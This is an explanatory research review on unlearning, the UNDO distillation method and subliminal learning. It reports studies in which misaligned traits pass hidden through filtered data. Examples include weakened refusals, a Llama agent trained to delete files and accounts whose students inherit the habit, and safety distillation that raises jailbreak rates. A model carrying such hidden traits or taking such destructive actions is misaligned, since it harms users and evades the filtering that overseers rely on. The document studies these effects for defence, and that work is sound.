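The unlearning appeared to work well. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what a model would score by giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. GradDiff raised the Korean loss to 35.1, which means the model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

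They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student of the same size. The student trained on the original mixture of text, including Korean, for as many steps as the original pretraining. Under the relearning attack, every student regained the unwanted skill more slowly than its teacher, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher could still solve more of the unwanted problems than the MaxEnt teacher, and its student relearned faster than the other students. You would expect this if a student learns whatever skill its teacher still shows.

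Distilling into a new model takes about as much compute as pretraining it again, but the method requires less labelling than filtering the data. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues started the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. They call the method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The student's starting weights are

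$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a network. The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model itself, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a fresh random network. Take a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of −0.20. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the new weight is $0.4 \times 0.50 - 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.188$. Most of the damage here comes from shrinking the weight, and the value of $\beta$ made little difference in most of their tests.

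Distillation then repairs the student until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skill, or until it has seen the pretraining data once. More damage made the student more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while the arithmetic models needed at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on filtered data with 60–80% of the compute, measured in training steps. The compute saving is smaller than this suggests because each distillation step also runs the teacher, which adds roughly a third to the step's compute when the two models are the same size.

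UNDO also resisted relearning better than two earlier defences, SAM and RepNoise. SAM trains the model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on its outputs, and RepNoise adds noise to the model's hidden features for forbidden text. Both lost much of their protection over 500 steps of relearning.

UNDO's results were less impressive on a real pretrained model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B after unlearning the hazardous biology and cybersecurity topics in WMDP. The resulting models resisted seven kinds of relearning attack better than models that had undergone only MaxEnt or RMU unlearning. But they lost about five points on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability.

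Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Gemma-2-2B was originally trained on, so they kept $\alpha$ at 0.25. With $\alpha$ at 0.35, the repaired model scored 37% on MMLU, down from 55% for the original. At 0.6, the setting that had worked well in the small models, it scored 25%, no better than guessing. A company with its own pretraining data could repair more damage, but nobody has yet shown that the small-model results hold for larger models.

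The first of two main objections researchers have raised to this approach concerns the unlearning step. If an unlearned model produces noise on harmful text and behaves normally elsewhere, it works much like a classifier. A developer could instead train a classifier on the same few labels, use it to discard harmful text and distil the original model on the rest.

Distilling from the original model can pass on a secret even when the training text is harmless. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and the developer wants the student to learn about only one. The filtered training text still contains a sentence about the permitted city. At the word that names the city, the original model assigns a high probability to both cities, so the student learns both. A teacher that has undergone unlearning avoids this only if it also assigns a lower probability to the secret city in that sentence.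 The experiments above do not establish whether methods such as RMU achieve this.

The other objection is the amount of compute required. Getting half the robustness of data filtering took about 30% of the compute for full retraining, far more than ordinary unlearning needs. Defenders reply that companies already distil many of their models, so an unlearning step beforehand would add little compute. Training a lightly damaged student could also serve as a low-compute trial before a full run.

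### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A teacher that has undergone unlearning is useful because the student cannot copy what the teacher's outputs do not reveal, but it is hard to know what they reveal. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment. The teacher, a language model instructed to love owls, continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any answer that refers to the trait, then fine-tune the original model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now says "owl" much more often. Cloud's group found the same effect with computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers.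 Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, note that the transferred traits included misaligned behaviour.

Several controls suggest that the numbers contain no message that any reader could decode. The effect mostly disappears when teacher and student come from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer also eliminates the effect. The signal therefore seems to depend on how one particular model produces numbers.

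### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud's group also proved a theorem about a single step of gradient descent. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The student then learns to match some of the teacher's outputs on an arbitrary input. Let $J$ be the matrix of gradients of those outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, so with a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the student's first step is

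$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

Its overlap with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^\top \Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is. If the teacher took a gradient step on a loss $L_T$ with learning rate $\eta_T$, then its change is $\Delta = -\eta_T \nabla L_T$, and the student's step changes $L_T$ by about $-\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\|J\Delta\|^2$. For small steps, even training on meaningless inputs lowers $L_T$ or leaves it unchanged.

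Suppose a teacher and student start with the same two weights, and the teacher then takes the step $\Delta = (0.2, 0)$. The student is trained to match the teacher's output on a noise image, where the gradient of that output with respect to the weights is $(1, 2)$. The teacher's output is therefore 0.2 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student's step is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times (1,2) = (0.1, 0.2)$. This is half of the teacher's change to the first weight, plus an unnecessary change to the second. Near the starting weights, the teacher's loss depends only on the first weight, so the student's loss on the teacher's task also falls.

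If the teacher and student started from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs would come from those weights and not from what the teacher had learned, so the guarantee would not hold.

The theorem covers very little of a real training run. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as applying near the starting point that the teacher and student share. As the teacher moves further from that point, its signal at first becomes clearer, but the student can recover a smaller share of the teacher's change.

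Kitkana and Arora tested what happens over many training steps. They gave a small MNIST classifier ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the first ten. The student started from the teacher's initial random weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of pure noise. It never saw a digit or a label, yet it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

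At each step, they compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved digit classification. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but their overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed that overlap from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. This small overlap therefore caused nearly all the transfer.

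They also tried a proposed defence called liminal training, which penalises the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model and gradually removes the penalty. The penalty delayed the transfer but did not prevent it, and accuracy still reached 49%.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, attribute the transfer to the layers that both sets of outputs share. Their analysis predicts that using more extra outputs transfers more of the skill, and that noise works better than structured pictures because it activates the shared features more evenly.

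### What carries the trait in a language model

In a language model, only a few of the training tokens seem to pass on the teacher's trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the transfer to these "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would predict different numbers. Leaving them out of the training loss mostly prevents the transfer.

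Blank and colleagues suggest how such tokens can teach a preference. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's hidden activations in a roughly constant direction. Adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the activations can change behaviour in a similar way. The shift also slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same weights can reproduce those changes by learning a similar shift, which then affects its answers about animals.

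When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred, even though the instruction was still in its prompt. Undoing the matching shift in a trained student removed more than half of the acquired preference. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make the original model prefer those animals, and students did not acquire those preferences from numbers either. A vector taken from one model also explained little about the numbers a different model wrote, which fits the failure of transfer between models.

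*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits can transfer imprecisely. When the traits were 30 favourite colours, students often shifted towards colours related to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more strongly than towards that favourite.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how complicated the change can be. Transfer was strongest at a middle rank, which differed between animals, and it vanished under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three language models.

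Whether a student shows a trait acquired from its teacher also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. At the best rank, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. A student trained with a different prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, but in only 0.9% when tested with the default prompt. A developer who tests a student under only one prompt could therefore miss an acquired trait.

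Sharing weights is not enough on its own to pass on traits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) distilled between checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining. Transfer was almost absent in the first 2,000 steps and generally grew as either the teacher or the student came from a later checkpoint. It also occurred between different checkpoints, so the two models' weights need not match exactly.

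A teacher can sometimes pass on a trait without writing the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's attempts, and the student still acquired the teacher's trait in some settings. In others, the researchers could not establish any transfer.

### From favourite animals to unsafe behaviour

A preference for owls is harmless, so later researchers tested behaviour that matters for safety. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model less likely to refuse requests by subtracting a steering vector, then had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They fine-tuned the original model on those answers and tested it on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer. The first row is a control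 in which the teacher was not steered.

| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

Konig and colleagues measure transfer as the student's increase over the control divided by the teacher's increase. For Qwen at the highest strength, this ratio is $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$. Qwen's students gradually became less safe as the teacher did. Llama's students barely changed until the teacher was answering nearly everything, and then the ratio rose to between 0.25 and 0.32. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's safety training resists the signal up to a point.

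The control rules out harm from fine-tuning in general, since both sets of students trained on the same prompts. It does not show that the signal was invisible, because a teacher with weakened refusals may answer even harmless questions in a more compliant style, which a student could copy in the ordinary way. Konig and colleagues did not try random steering vectors or students from another model family, either of which would help tell these explanations apart.

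Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) used stronger controls in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B model to delete files and accounts whenever it could, then had it write plans for harmless tasks such as producing reports. They removed every plan that contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. They tested this student on tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

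Their most useful control was a teacher trained on the same tasks in the same format, but with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. In one test the student only chose an action, and in another it could investigate first and its actions took effect.

| Model | Chose a destructive action first (%) | Runs in which it destroyed something (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2 | 6.4 |
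| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4 | 5.4 |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 33.9 |

Part of the effect in the first test came from the format of the plans. The teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and students that copied this format sometimes went straight to a destructive action. But in the second test, the student of the deleting teacher still destroyed something three times as often as the student of the reversible-action teacher.

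The results varied widely between runs. Three students of teachers that delete chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. A second language model checked the filtered plans for any hint of deletion and found only one bad example in 1,200. Removing it did not reduce the average transfer.

Dang and colleagues could not find what transmitted the behaviour. One possible explanation is the filter, which discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teachers' plans. The selection of remaining tasks may have contained information that no single plan did. But with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the plans and the behaviour still transferred.

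### Distilling refusals

If unsafe behaviour can pass from teacher to student, a developer might hope to pass on safe behaviour the same way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected its responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three open models on those responses. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages that were not in the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these test prompts.

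| Student | Before (%) | Trained on all responses (%) | Trained on simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training three student models on a safer model's responses raised the jailbreak success rate for all three, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Llama's increase was not statistically significant, but the increases for the other two persisted across repeated runs. LoRA was not the cause, because Gemma's rate also reached 19.8% when all its weights were trained.

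Zhang and colleagues suspected that the teacher's more careful responses were the cause. A language model judge classed 57% of the responses as simple refusals and about a third as borderline. The borderline responses included safe discussions of sensitive subjects and harmless ways of taking part in a role-play. A student that copies such responses may learn to engage with harmful prompts without learning where the teacher stops. When the researchers trained the students on only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, and Gemma's increase shrank to 7 points.

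This supports their explanation, but the filtered dataset was also smaller, which may account for some of the difference. Removing these responses did not protect other abilities either. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 70.4% to 62.6% with all the responses and to 61.5% with only simple refusals.

By contrast, the consistency training described in the previous section used a model's own refusals as targets and sharply reduced jailbreaks. The source of the refusals is not the only difference, because consistency training also showed the student disguised requests, whereas Zhang's students had to generalise to new prompts and languages.

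The students trained only on o1-mini's final responses, not on the reasoning that precedes them. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model keeps its refusals when it learns to reason from a teacher's written reasoning.

### How the results fit together

The table compares the main experiments by where the student started and what its teacher's outputs showed.

| Experiment | Student's starting weights | What the teacher's outputs showed | Result |
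|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the oracle | A model that knew Korean | No knowledge of Korean | Relearned Korean quickly |
| Matching the oracle | Random | No knowledge of Korean | Relearned it as slowly as the oracle |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Random | A suppressed skill | Relearned it more slowly than the teacher |
| Numbers from an owl-loving model | The teacher's, without the instruction | Slight shifts in the choice of numbers | Often came to prefer owls |
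| The same numbers | A different base model | The same shifts | Mostly no change |
| Refusals from o1-mini | Another company's chat model | Refusals and careful partial answers | Usually became easier to jailbreak |

A student's starting weights matter for two reasons. They can already contain the unwanted skill, in which case training on the teacher's outputs may only hide it. They can also be the same weights the teacher started from, in which case training on the teacher's outputs can produce the teacher's internal change in the student, even if the outputs changed only slightly. New random weights avoid both problems. The MNIST student's starting weights were random but not new, because its teacher had started from the same ones.

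Lee and colleagues did not test whether a student that started from its teacher's original random weights would recover the hidden skill. The one-step theorem gives some reason to worry that it would. But Stanton's group found that starting image classifiers from their teacher's untrained weights did not make them agree more closely with the teacher, so the risk after a long training run may be small.

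Transfer also depends on whether the trait or capability is active while the teacher produces the data. A teacher that loves owls has that preference active while it writes numbers, and removing the steering vector during generation stops the transfer. A model trained with MaxEnt gives nearly equal probabilities on Korean text, which leaves a student little to copy. Hidden knowledge that does not affect the outputs should be much harder to pass on than a preference that does.

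Some results do not fit the view that transfer depends on shared weights, since transfer between model families should then be weak. Dang and colleagues distilled their deletion-prone Llama into Qwen, which then chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2%. However, one of the three Qwen students became less destructive, and the researchers ran their format controls only on Llama, so the Qwen students may just have copied the habit of acting immediately. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects. Such prompts may let a teacher express its trait in ways that any model can learn.

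In their studies of LoRA, Nief and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues did. It is unclear why small image networks acquire a hidden skill when all their weights are trained, while language models seem to need LoRA. Cloud's group got its most consistent results by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through the company's own service, and OpenAI has not said which method that service uses.
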